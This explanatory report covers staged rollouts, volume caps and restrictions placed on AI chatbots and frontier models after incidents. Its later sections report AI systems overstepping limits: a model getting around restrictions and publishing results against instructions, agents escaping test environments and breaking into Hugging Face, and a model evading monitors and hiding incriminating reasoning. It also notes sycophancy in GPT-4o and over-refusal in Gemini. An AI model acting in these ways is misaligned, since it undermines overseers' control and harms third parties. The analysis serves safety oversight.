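| Volume kept | Queries a day | Days needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50 million | 6 |
| A tenth | 5 million | 60 |
| A hundredth | 500,000 | 600 |

These figures are optimistic. They assume that the operator notices every failure, and if it notices only half, the waits double. They also assume that the remaining queries resemble normal use, which is unlikely if only trusted customers on an allowlist still have access. Finally, they treat queries as independent, although one person may send hundreds about the same thing. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that statistical guarantees for language models must allow for such dependence,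 and for repeated use and adaptation.

A single failure raises the requirement from 300 million queries to about 474 million. Restarting the count from zero instead, without a new repair, gives a bad system unlimited attempts to pass. A model with a failure rate of one in 100 million queries has a 5% chance of passing the first 300 million. If the operator restarts the count after every failure, the model will eventually pass, on average after about 38 days at full volume.

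The rule also helps choose the steps of a rollout. After *n* uses without a failure, the data are compatible with up to about 3*m*/*n* expected failures in the next *m* uses. If use is proportional to the number of users, each step in Apple's schedule keeps this limit between about three and six for the following day. Going from one day at 1% directly to 100% would raise it to 300. An operator lifting a volume cap could use the same calculation to size each increase.

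An operator may also want to know the chance that the next session will contain a kind of failure it has not yet seen. A classic estimate is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once, divided by the number of sessions. If 12 kinds of failure have each appeared once in 10,000 sessions, the estimate is 0.12%. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) developed an upper bound on this chance that remains valid under repeated checks, and applied it to records of real coding agents. They designed it for deciding when to stop testing before release, but an operator could use similar reasoning to decide when to end a canary.

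### The same calculation for driverless cars

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a US research institute, made the best-known calculation of this kind in 2016. They calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show they were as safe as human drivers, who were then involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reported that the cars would need to travel 275 million miles without a death to show this with 95% confidence. The figure follows from the rule of three, since three divided by 1.09 per 100 million is 275 million. A fleet of 100 cars travelling at 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

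Even that distance would establish only an upper limit on the death rate. To estimate the rate to within 20%, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take about 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

Actual fleets have taken a long time to approach the lower figure. Waymo's cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025 and passed 200 million in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Researchers could measure more common harms much sooner. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a comparison over only 7.1 million miles, in which Waymo's rate of crashes with a reported injury was 80% below the human benchmark.

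AI operators could also track common, less serious failures as an early sign of rare, serious ones. This works only if the two have similar causes. A chatbot that makes fewer factual errors after a fix has not necessarily become less likely to help someone build a weapon.

Aviation's target for catastrophic failures is less than one per billion flight hours, which regulators cannot verify by observation because doing so would take three billion hours without a failure. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out that engineers treat the figure as a target for their safety argument, not as a measurement. It adds that AI researchers lack the base rates and the manageable list of failure modes needed for a comparable calculation.

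### Lower exposure means slower learning

A cap reduces the number of failures that occur before the operator can respond to the first one. It does not reduce the number of failures an operator has to risk to collect a given amount of evidence, because the expected number of failures in 300 million queries is the same whether they take six days or 600.

Suppose a repaired model still fails once in a million queries, and the operator needs two days to notice a failure and withdraw the model. At 50 million queries a day, the model would fail about 100 more times in those two days. Under a 1% cap, it would fail about once. The cap is therefore most useful when failures take a long time to detect. If they become visible within seconds, as Netflix's did, a long stage at low volume mainly delays finding out whether the repair worked.

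A small rollout can increase the total damage. Xu and colleagues give the example of a change that reduces revenue by 1%. Running it on 10% of traffic for two weeks would not be enough to detect the loss, and would lose as much revenue as running it on all traffic for 1.4 days. Running it on 50% of traffic for two days would be enough to detect the loss, and would lose only as much as one day at full traffic. This argument applies to losses that a company can tolerate while it learns. It does not justify exposing more people to a possible catastrophe to measure the risk sooner.

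### What offline tests can replace

Offline tests avoid part of this trade-off because they expose no one. After an incident, a developer could use the simulation method of Williams and colleagues to test a repaired model on a million stored conversations without waiting for a million new users.

This is a good first check for common failures. When the real rate of a category of disallowed content changed by at least half, Williams and colleagues predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual test prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, their forecasts of the rates were no better on average than assuming each rate would stay the same as in the previous model. They trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which better engineering could reduce.

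Agents are harder to replay because they act on files and websites that change. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a test in which another model, with access to saved records and a copy of the original code, imitated the agents' tools. An automated judge could hardly tell the simulated sessions from real ones.

OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and it treats the method as a complement to tests by people who try to make the model misbehave. Because the replay covers only one reply, it cannot show how a user would respond to the new model over weeks or how an attacker would adapt to it. Offline tests can shorten the first stages of a rollout, but the operator still needs live traffic to learn how people use the repaired system.

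### Three changes that skipped the stages

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, a US security company, sent out a faulty configuration file that crashed Windows computers running its software. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, according to Microsoft's estimate, 8.5 million machines had crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. CrowdStrike's review found that customers could delay new versions of the main software, but that files of this type went to everyone at once. The company promised to release them in stages, starting with a small canary group. If it had stopped after a first stage covering 1% of the affected machines, about 85,000 would have crashed.

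The Google Cloud outage of 12 June 2025 came from code that engineers had released in stages, region by region, two weeks earlier. The faulty part ran only when it received a particular kind of policy data. It never ran during the rollout, so the rollout proved nothing about it. When policy data with blank fields arrived on 12 June, Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds, and the service that checks customers' requests crashed in every region. Google concluded in its report that it would have caught the problem in staging if engineers had put the new code behind a switch and turned it on gradually.

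Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for a large share of the internet, had an outage on 5 December 2025 while trying to protect its customers from a newly disclosed software vulnerability. Its engineers introduced one change gradually, then turned off an internal testing tool through a separate system that sends settings to all servers within seconds. Turning off the tool caused errors for about 25 minutes on sites that accounted for roughly 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handled.

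All three companies already had ways to release changes gradually, but they released the change that caused the damage through a faster process. An AI company could make the same mistake if it stages new model versions but sends new system prompts, filter settings or tool permissions to everyone at once. These cases do not show how often staging works, because companies rarely publish reports on faults they caught in a canary release.

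### What carries over to AI models

Canary releases suit AI faults that resemble ordinary software faults. If a new version returns garbled text or calls the same tool in an endless loop, the operator of a busy service will usually detect the problem within minutes and can return users to the old version. Even for these faults, the research is thin. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) observes that studies of canary releases mostly concern software and measure engagement or system performance. Little formal work has examined releasing models while their inputs are changing.

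Engagement can also be the wrong measure. Users may like a model that flatters them, as the early testers of the GPT-4o update discussed in the next section apparently did. Such a model would pass a canary test that measures only satisfaction, so the operator needs at least one metric that measures the harm it is worried about.

Agents are harder to roll back because switching to the old version does not restore a deleted file or recall an email. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) suggests limiting an agent's permissions as well as its traffic during a canary, and recording any actions needed to undo its effects. It also recommends setting an explicit stop condition and deciding in advance who has the authority to stop the test. The agent should not be able to modify itself during the canary, because the engineers would then be monitoring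 a different system from the one they approved.

Staged rollouts work poorly against misuse. A random 1% of users may include no skilled attackers, so a canary without incidents is little evidence of how well the model will withstand them. Attackers who want the new version can open accounts until one receives it. A rollback cannot retrieve dangerous instructions they have already obtained. Google's calculations for canaries cover only failed requests and explicitly exclude incidents such as data leaks.

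Psychological harm can take too long to appear during a staged rollout. Emotional dependence on a chatbot may develop over weeks, while Apple's entire rollout schedule takes seven days. To measure slow effects, LinkedIn keeps a small group, such as 5% of users, on the old version for more than a month and compares them with everyone else. An AI company could do the same and survey both groups, but by the time it found a harmful effect, the other 95% would have been using the new model for weeks. Giving the new model to only 5% at first would protect more people, but it would delay full release until the comparison was complete.

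## Chatbots and image generators that were capped after incidents

Several companies have restricted a chatbot or image generator after a public incident. They were responding to disturbing, false or abusive output rather than dangerous capabilities, which the next section covers. Bing Chat is the best-documented case because Microsoft published the size of its cap, some of the usage data behind it, and most of the steps it took to relax the cap.

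### Bing Chat

Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot built into its search engine, to a limited group of testers on 7 February 2023. Within days, some testers published alarming conversations with it. The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose wrote that it called itself Sydney, talked about hacking computers and spreading misinformation, and urged him to leave his wife (*I'm deeply frightened by Bing's artificial intelligence after testing it. Here's why*, reprinted in The Irish Times, 2023). Prakash (2023) reported that it told another journalist it felt "betrayed and angry".

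Microsoft had already linked the trouble to long conversations. It reported in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into an unsuitable tone. Microsoft explained that the model could lose track of which question it was answering and sometimes copied the user's tone. Still, 71% of testers gave the AI answers a thumbs up.

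On 17 February, ten days after launch, Microsoft limited Bing chat to five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. In *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, the company explained that very long sessions could confuse the model. It said the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns, and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

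Only the daily limit was strictly a volume cap. The session limit was a kind of reset that O'Brien and colleagues class as a capability restriction, and a determined user could still have ten short conversations a day. Five turns was a third of the length at which Microsoft had reported trouble, which left a wide safety margin. But Microsoft did not say how many conversations lasted six to 14 turns, so outsiders cannot tell how much harmless use the session limit cut short.

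Testers soon asked for longer conversations, and Microsoft began to relax the cap the following Tuesday, as Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back* reported. Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions* attributed the original problem to "a handful of cases" and acknowledged that the company's internal testing would not typically find such long sessions. Microsoft then raised the limits repeatedly until June. Some dates below are those of the first news report, so the change may have come slightly earlier.

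| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| 4 March | 8 | 100 |
| 7 March | 8 | 120 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| 14 March | 15 | 150 |
| 25 March | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

Microsoft explained these steps only informally, often in executives' posts on Twitter. Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023) quotes Mikhail Parakhin, a senior executive on the project, who wrote that the chatbot needed a new version of its prompt before Microsoft could allow more turns. Parakhin also confirmed the increase to eight turns, which Microsoft had not advertised, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session* (2023). A few days later he wrote that the limits seemed "to be holding up fine" (Neowin, *Bing Chat now has 120 daily turns*,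 2023). His colleague Yusuf Mehdi justified the move to ten turns by citing "steady progress with quality of experience" (Neowin, *Bing Chat increases individual chat turns sessions from 8 to 10*, 2023).

Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023) dates the 20-turn limit to 25 March, a Saturday, and Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023) reports that Microsoft tested it over a weekend before confirming it. Microsoft's engineers apparently watched the effect of each increase, as in a staged rollout, but the company did not say what they were measuring or what result would have stopped the next increase.

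Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Sidebar In Stable Edge Browser & Bing Chat Limits Increase* (2023) reported that the session limit returned to 15 turns in mid-March, the length at which the failures had begun. Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* reported a further doubling. If length alone had caused the failures, they should have come back. They did not return on a scale that attracted the same attention, so other changes probably explain much of the improvement.

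In early March, Microsoft announced a choice of tones, a counter showing users how many turns they had left, and changes to behaviour that had made some replies seem "defensive or adversarial". Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), a longer description from April, lists the turn limit alongside a waiting list, compulsory user accounts, automated filters and instructions to the model.

The cap also applied per user, and the number of users was growing. Bing as a whole reached 100 million daily users in early March, according to Windows Central's *Everything new for Bing*. Total exposure may have risen even while the cap was in force, but Microsoft did not publish the total number of chat turns.

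### Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to characters other users have created, and it attracted many teenagers. One of them, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024, minutes after exchanging messages with one of its chatbots. His mother sued the company that October, and other families later sued too. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) describes a Texas case in which families allege that a chatbot suggested killing one's parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on screen time. The US Federal Trade Commission was also examining how chatbots from Character.AI and six other companies affected children.

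On 29 October 2025, a year after the first of these lawsuits, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November, while adults would keep it. Until then, it limited minors to two hours a day and said it would lower the limit over the following weeks. Minors made up about 10% of its 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), so the change affected roughly two million people.

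The company cited news reports and questions from regulators about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". Futurism noted that the announcement left out the lawsuits. If the concern is the amount of conversation rather than its content, limiting time is a natural response because a better filter would not solve the problem.

A gradual reduction can also make withdrawal easier for people who depend on a product. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the plaintiffs, told Nolan that the company had not addressed how suddenly cutting off emotionally dependent young users might affect them psychologically. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on the platform, cites reports of teenagers using it for as long as seven hours a day. The two-hour limit would have cut such a user's time by about 70% but would not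 have affected someone who chatted for an hour a day.

The reduction may also have been less gradual than it sounded. Jones, in *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*, reported that most teenagers' access began to fall below two hours only in the week of the deadline. According to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, open-ended chat for under-18s ended on 25 November as planned. Teenagers could still use other features, such as interactive stories. Character.AI announced no conditions for restoring chat to minors.

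Little evidence exists on whether the change reduced harm. Teenagers could get around it by lying about their age, which Hwb, the Welsh government's education website, warned was easy to do. Character.AI promised a new age-checking system, but Bloomberg's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported doubts about how it would work. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* says that young people were still getting in, though its evidence is anecdotal. The number who moved to other companion chatbots is unknown.

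Some teenagers wanted narrower restrictions. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' reliance on companion chatbots, quotes one who had used an app to manage their mental health and lost access because of their age. Others accepted age limits but wanted the company to block sexual content and leave emotional support and creative writing available. The study also includes a user whose chatbot continued a sexual roleplay after the user said they were underage, so blocking only sexual content would have required better enforcement than that chatbot had.

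Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) blames "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" without saying how much the loss of teenage users contributed.

### Grok's image tool

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers posts on his social network X. In late December 2025, users discovered that it would undress people in photographs. The Decoder traces the surge of images to 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour over a single day, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

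The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, later estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images between 29 December and 9 January. As Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains, the centre took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok produced in that period and classed 65% of them as sexualised. The sample included 101 sexualised images of people who were probably children, which implies about 23,000 in total. Because that estimate rests on only 101 images, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The centre also used AI for some of the classification, which adds further uncertainty.

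xAI at first answered journalists only with "legacy media lies", according to PBS. Late on Thursday 8 January 2026, about a week after the flood began, a post from Grok on X limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers. Outsiders cannot calculate the size of this cut because X does not publish subscriber numbers. Holyrood also found a large gap in the restriction, since anyone could still create images free of charge through Grok's separate app and website.

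The best argument for the paywall was that subscribers are easier to hold accountable, because they have given X their names and payment details. The company later gave this reason itself. But its first announcement linked to a subscription page, and critics saw an attempt to make money from the scandal. SpaceDaily quotes a spokesperson for the British prime minister as saying that the change turned the creation of unlawful images "into a premium service". An EU spokesman objected that the images were unacceptable whether or not users paid for them. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) reports similar complaints.

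Their objection follows from the earlier comparison of benefits and harms. Undressing real people without consent is always harmful, but most of the images Grok could generate were harmless, so the obvious remedy was to restrict content.

On 14 January, six days after the paywall, X announced a restriction on Grok's image editing. DW reports that it stopped Grok's account on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* explains that X also blocked the creation of such images in places where they are illegal. The paywall stayed in place on X. By then Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok, and California had opened an investigation. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, continued its investigation after the change. Crowell & Moring note that Ofcom could fine X up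 to £18 million or 10% of its global revenue.

There is little evidence about the paywall's effect. A news report carried by LexisNexis (2026) describes a "noticeable decline" in explicit deepfakes the day after the paywall began but gives no number. The centre's sample ended on that same day, so nearly all of it came from before the change. According to Engadget, the separate Grok app was reportedly still undressing real people in images after 14 January.

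### Google's AI Overviews

In May 2024, Google began showing all US users AI Overviews, which are AI-generated summaries placed above the usual search results. People soon shared screenshots of absurd answers, including advice to put glue on pizza and eat a small rock every day.

Liz Reid, Google's head of search, described more than a dozen technical changes in a blog post on 30 May, about two weeks after the launch. Google did not announce a cap, but several of the changes were scope restrictions that also reduced the volume of summaries. Google improved its detection of nonsensical questions, stopped showing summaries for some kinds of search where they had not helped, and tightened its rules for health questions. Reid also said that Google would use less satire and fewer forum posts as sources, to try to improve the remaining answers.

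BrightEdge, a search marketing company, reported in June that the share of searches with a summary had fallen from 84% to 15% in its tracking data. Google disputed the figures, saying they did not match its own. Even if they were accurate, the incident would not explain the whole fall, since the decline, according to Wired, began before the pizza answers became famous. The earlier and later figures may also describe different groups of users, because before the May launch most people saw the summaries only if they had signed up for an experiment.

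Google expanded the feature again over the following months, and by October 2024 it had reached more than 100 countries. The company never said what level of accuracy it required before expanding. Reid did report that summaries violated Google's content policies on fewer than one in seven million unique queries where they appeared. That rate is a poor measure of the original problem, because a summary can be wrong without breaking a content policy.

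### Gemini's images of people

Google had responded more strictly in February 2024, when users found that its Gemini chatbot produced historically false pictures, such as racially diverse German soldiers from the Nazi era. On 22 February, three weeks after launching the image tool, Google stopped it from generating pictures of people. Users could still make other pictures, so this was a scope restriction, although it reduced the number of images of people to zero.

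Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained the next day that the company had tuned the tool to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. He promised extensive testing before the feature returned but did not say what standard the feature would have to meet.

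Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expected the feature back within weeks, but the repair took six months. On 28 August 2024 Google began to restore it with a new image model, first in English and only for customers on paid plans. Google did not allow the new version to make photorealistic pictures of identifiable people or any pictures of children.

xAI limited its image tool to paying users while the fault was still present, whereas Google first withdrew the faulty feature and then tested a repair on paying users. Google's approach is closer to the staged rollouts in the previous section, although paying users are not a random sample and may use the tool differently from others. Google did not publish error rates for the old and new versions, so outsiders had to judge the repair by trying it.

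### The GPT-4o rollback and retirement

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back a faulty update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, without needing to cap use. It had finished releasing the update on 25 April, and users quickly complained that the model had become sycophantic, praising bad ideas and endorsing harmful decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April to reduce the problem and began returning everyone to the previous version the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours.

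Before releasing the update, OpenAI had tested it on a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Its standard offline tests also looked good. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and gave more weight to the positive results. In a review published on 2 May, the company said this had been the wrong decision. It also suspected that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had encouraged the model to flatter people.

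A longer trial on the same small group would probably not have helped, because OpenAI was measuring user approval. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics were good.

OpenAI could roll back the update because it had a recent version that users already knew. Microsoft had no earlier Bing Chat to restore in February 2023, so it could only limit the chatbot, repair it while it was running or withdraw it. A cap is therefore more useful for a new product than for a faulty update to an old one, unless the old version has the same fault.

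OpenAI's later attempts to retire GPT-4o showed how much some users can lose when a model is withdrawn completely. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without a transition period. Many users protested, and some described losing a friend or a source of emotional support. OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days. In January 2026 it announced a new retirement date of 13 February, giving about two weeks' notice, and said that only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o each day. That could still be hundreds of thousands of people, and many complained again.

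Neither retirement was an emergency response to an incident, and the people who protested were not a representative sample. Still, the complaints suggest that the number of users is a poor measure of the harm from withdrawing a model, since a small group can depend on it heavily. A company could reduce that harm by closing access to new users first and giving existing users time to adjust.

### Why outsiders cannot measure the effects

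None of these companies published a comparison between users under a limit and similar users without one. Microsoft could easily have made a similar comparison when it relaxed the Bing cap, by giving a random half of users ten turns and the rest six, then comparing the rate of bad replies. Without such a comparison, a fall in incidents may reflect fading publicity, with fewer people trying to reproduce a famous failure, rather than any change in the system.

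For six days, X had the Grok paywall in place but had not yet announced the content restriction, which created a rare chance to study the two measures separately. A second random sample from those days, classified by the same method as the first, could have shown how the number and share of sexualised images changed. It would still have missed images made in the separate app and any made with other companies' tools.

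Researchers can sometimes build a comparison afterwards. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) did this for online forums after legal and platform changes in spring 2025. For each forum category of interest, it estimated what would have happened without the changes using a "synthetic control", a weighted average of other categories. After the changes, the AI-generated category on one website received about 103 more posts a week than its synthetic control. This gap was the most unusual of the 51 the study compared, giving a p-value of about 0.02.

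Requests on 4chan also rose, but that comparison had only ten categories, so its p-value could not fall below 0.1. The results suggest that closing one source of abusive images can send people elsewhere. They come from forums rather than an AI company's own users, so they do not show how many people Grok's paywall displaced.

Companies mostly chose to release figures on how few people a problem or a restriction affected. Microsoft reported the share of very long conversations, Google the rate of policy violations, and OpenAI the share of users who still chose GPT-4o. Microsoft's figure helps to estimate how much its cap restricted users, but not how much harm the cap prevented. For that, outsiders would need the number of harmful conversations per million turns before and after the cap, and the total number of turns in each period.

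The announcements were also vague about when a limit would end. Character.AI gave a date for tightening its limit, and Microsoft said early on that it planned to raise the daily cap to 100 turns. Neither is a reversal criterion, because neither depends on evidence that the system has become safer. Parakhin's requirement that Bing Chat have a new prompt before sessions could be longer came closest, but Microsoft did not have to show that the new prompt worked.

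## Frontier models held to fewer users in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic restricted their strongest models because the models had become good at breaking into computer systems, and some had acted without permission.

The companies intervened at different stages. A pause in training delays a future model without reducing current users' access. A limit set before release keeps exposure low from the first day. Throttling, in the strict sense, is only a cut made after an incident to a system already in use. When OpenAI and Anthropic made such cuts in 2026, they usually stopped the affected use completely and then restored part of it.

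### OpenAI's long-running model

In spring 2026 OpenAI was testing a model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. The company allowed limited, monitored use of the model internally. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, whereas this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case it published its results on a public website, despite instructions to share them only on the company's internal chat.

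OpenAI's existing tests had not caught these failures. The company responded in this order:

1. It paused access to the model.
2. It turned the observed failures into new tests.
3. It trained the model to remember instructions during long sessions, which its models had been bad at.
4. It built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session and alert the user.
5. It replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place.
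6. It restored limited internal access.

The main evidence for restoring access was the replay, in which the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the missed ones to be low in severity. One was an unsuccessful attempt to enter other employees' computing environments without a good reason, which a stricter reviewer might have rated more severe. OpenAI also acknowledged that the model would not necessarily attempt the same actions in a replay. It reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks after access returned.

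OpenAI did not say how many sessions those weeks included. By the rule of three, 300 sessions without a serious failure would rule out only failure rates above about 1%, while 30,000 would rule out rates above 0.01%. OpenAI also did not give the number of users, so outsiders cannot tell whether the restored group was smaller than the original one. The original limit applied before release, and the pause was a temporary withdrawal.

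The pause could not undo everything the model had done. OpenAI quickly took down the results the model had published, but other people had already copied the method. The copying did little harm, but people could also copy a leaked password or a dangerous recipe before anyone took it down.

### After the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI published this account on 20 July. The same day, its investigators linked suspicious activity on its own network to an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. During tests of hacking ability, several OpenAI models had escaped their isolated environment and broken into parts of both companies' systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model the company never intended to release was mainly responsible.

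A cap on customers would not have prevented this, because the exposure came from OpenAI's own tests. Limits on the tests might have helped. The main cause was agents that used extremely large amounts of compute on their tasks. Of the tasks agents discussed with one another without permission, 93% came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Removing those tasks, or limiting the effort an agent could spend on each one, would have targeted the problem much better than running fewer tests of every kind.

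OpenAI had also restarted the tests too early. After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, the company's security team repaired the affected service without understanding why it had failed, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had regained internet access, and within days they were inside Hugging Face's systems. An internal team had noticed some of the unwanted behaviour in late May, but the people handling the outage did not recognise its importance.

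OpenAI detected the activity on 19 July and began stopping the tests. It then quarantined the main model's weights and imposed several wider restrictions, which OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes:

- **Use of models in research.** OpenAI paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed each type of work separately.
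- **Training of models meant for release.** It paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, for two weeks on its latest models.
- **The largest planned training run.** It held this run back until 28 August.

Only the first of these resembles throttling, since it reduced the use of existing models while some work continued. It also had a fairly clear criterion for reversal, because each type of work could resume once it met the new security requirements. OpenAI prioritized safety research, much as an allowlist protects essential customers. However, the company both wrote the requirements and decided whether the work met them.

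OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of flagging suspicious activity. For the most serious kind of alert, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers.

Faster detection can limit harm as much as a very deep cut in volume. In July, OpenAI took 11 days to detect the agents after they regained internet access. If harm grows in proportion to volume and time, responding within an hour at full volume would limit it as much as cutting volume to about 0.4% and still taking 11 days. This assumes that the monitor detects the problem immediately.

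### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had "critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its safety framework. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without human guidance at each step. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident, so the restrictions on its release were a response to its capabilities, not to harm it had caused.

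OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users and API customers would get it "in the coming days". The wait frustrated some users, and chief executive Sam Altman apologised, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*.

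The restriction on Astra's most advanced hacking abilities was meant to last longer. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI first gave these abilities to a small group of testers, including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI planned to widen access once it was confident that the model had "the right calibration" between helping defenders and limiting misuse, but it gave no measurable standard for this.

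OpenAI did publish evidence for the general release. When tested with requests for forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A persistent attacker could still get through, since ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, would succeed at least once 59% of the time. The company therefore also uses filters outside the model and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

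OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of trials, and Astra never did. In a separate simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra was harder to monitor. It was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. Some of the fall in flags may therefore be due to weaker detection.

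The limited first stage of the release lasted about a week, which can reveal common faults but gives little evidence about rare ones. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by 11 September, Astra was so heavily used that OpenAI had stopped new sign-ups for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to preserve capacity for existing subscribers. Closing sign-ups is a volume cap, but OpenAI imposed this one because computing capacity was limited.

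On 20 September, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after another research model gained limited internet access. The pause lasted until 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reported that the company's kill switch had failed. During the pause, OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent, and OpenAI needed to balance this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

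One measure stopped work on future models and the other kept a new version from users, so neither was throttling. Neither measure applied to GPT-6 Astra, which was already in service.

OpenAI had said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company moved frontier training offline and used its strongest models to look for ways out. OpenAI also introduced a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. By contrast, when Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks in November, its chief executive said no incident had prompted the delay (Wright, 2026, *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl*).

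### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview from the start because of its hacking ability. Access to this model and its successors changed several times in three months:

| Date in 2026 | Change in access |
|---|---|
| Early April | About 50 organisations receive Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | Anthropic announces access for about 150 more |
| 9 June | The public receives Fable 5, and existing Mythos users can move to Mythos 5 |
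| 12 June | Anthropic suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone |
| 26 June | The US government approves the return of Mythos 5 for some US organisations |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The first group included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also had access, according to Anthropic's description of the programme, *Claude Project Glasswing*. They used the model to look for flaws in their own and other important software. The limit was therefore meant mainly to give defenders a head start, although it also reduced opportunities for misuse.

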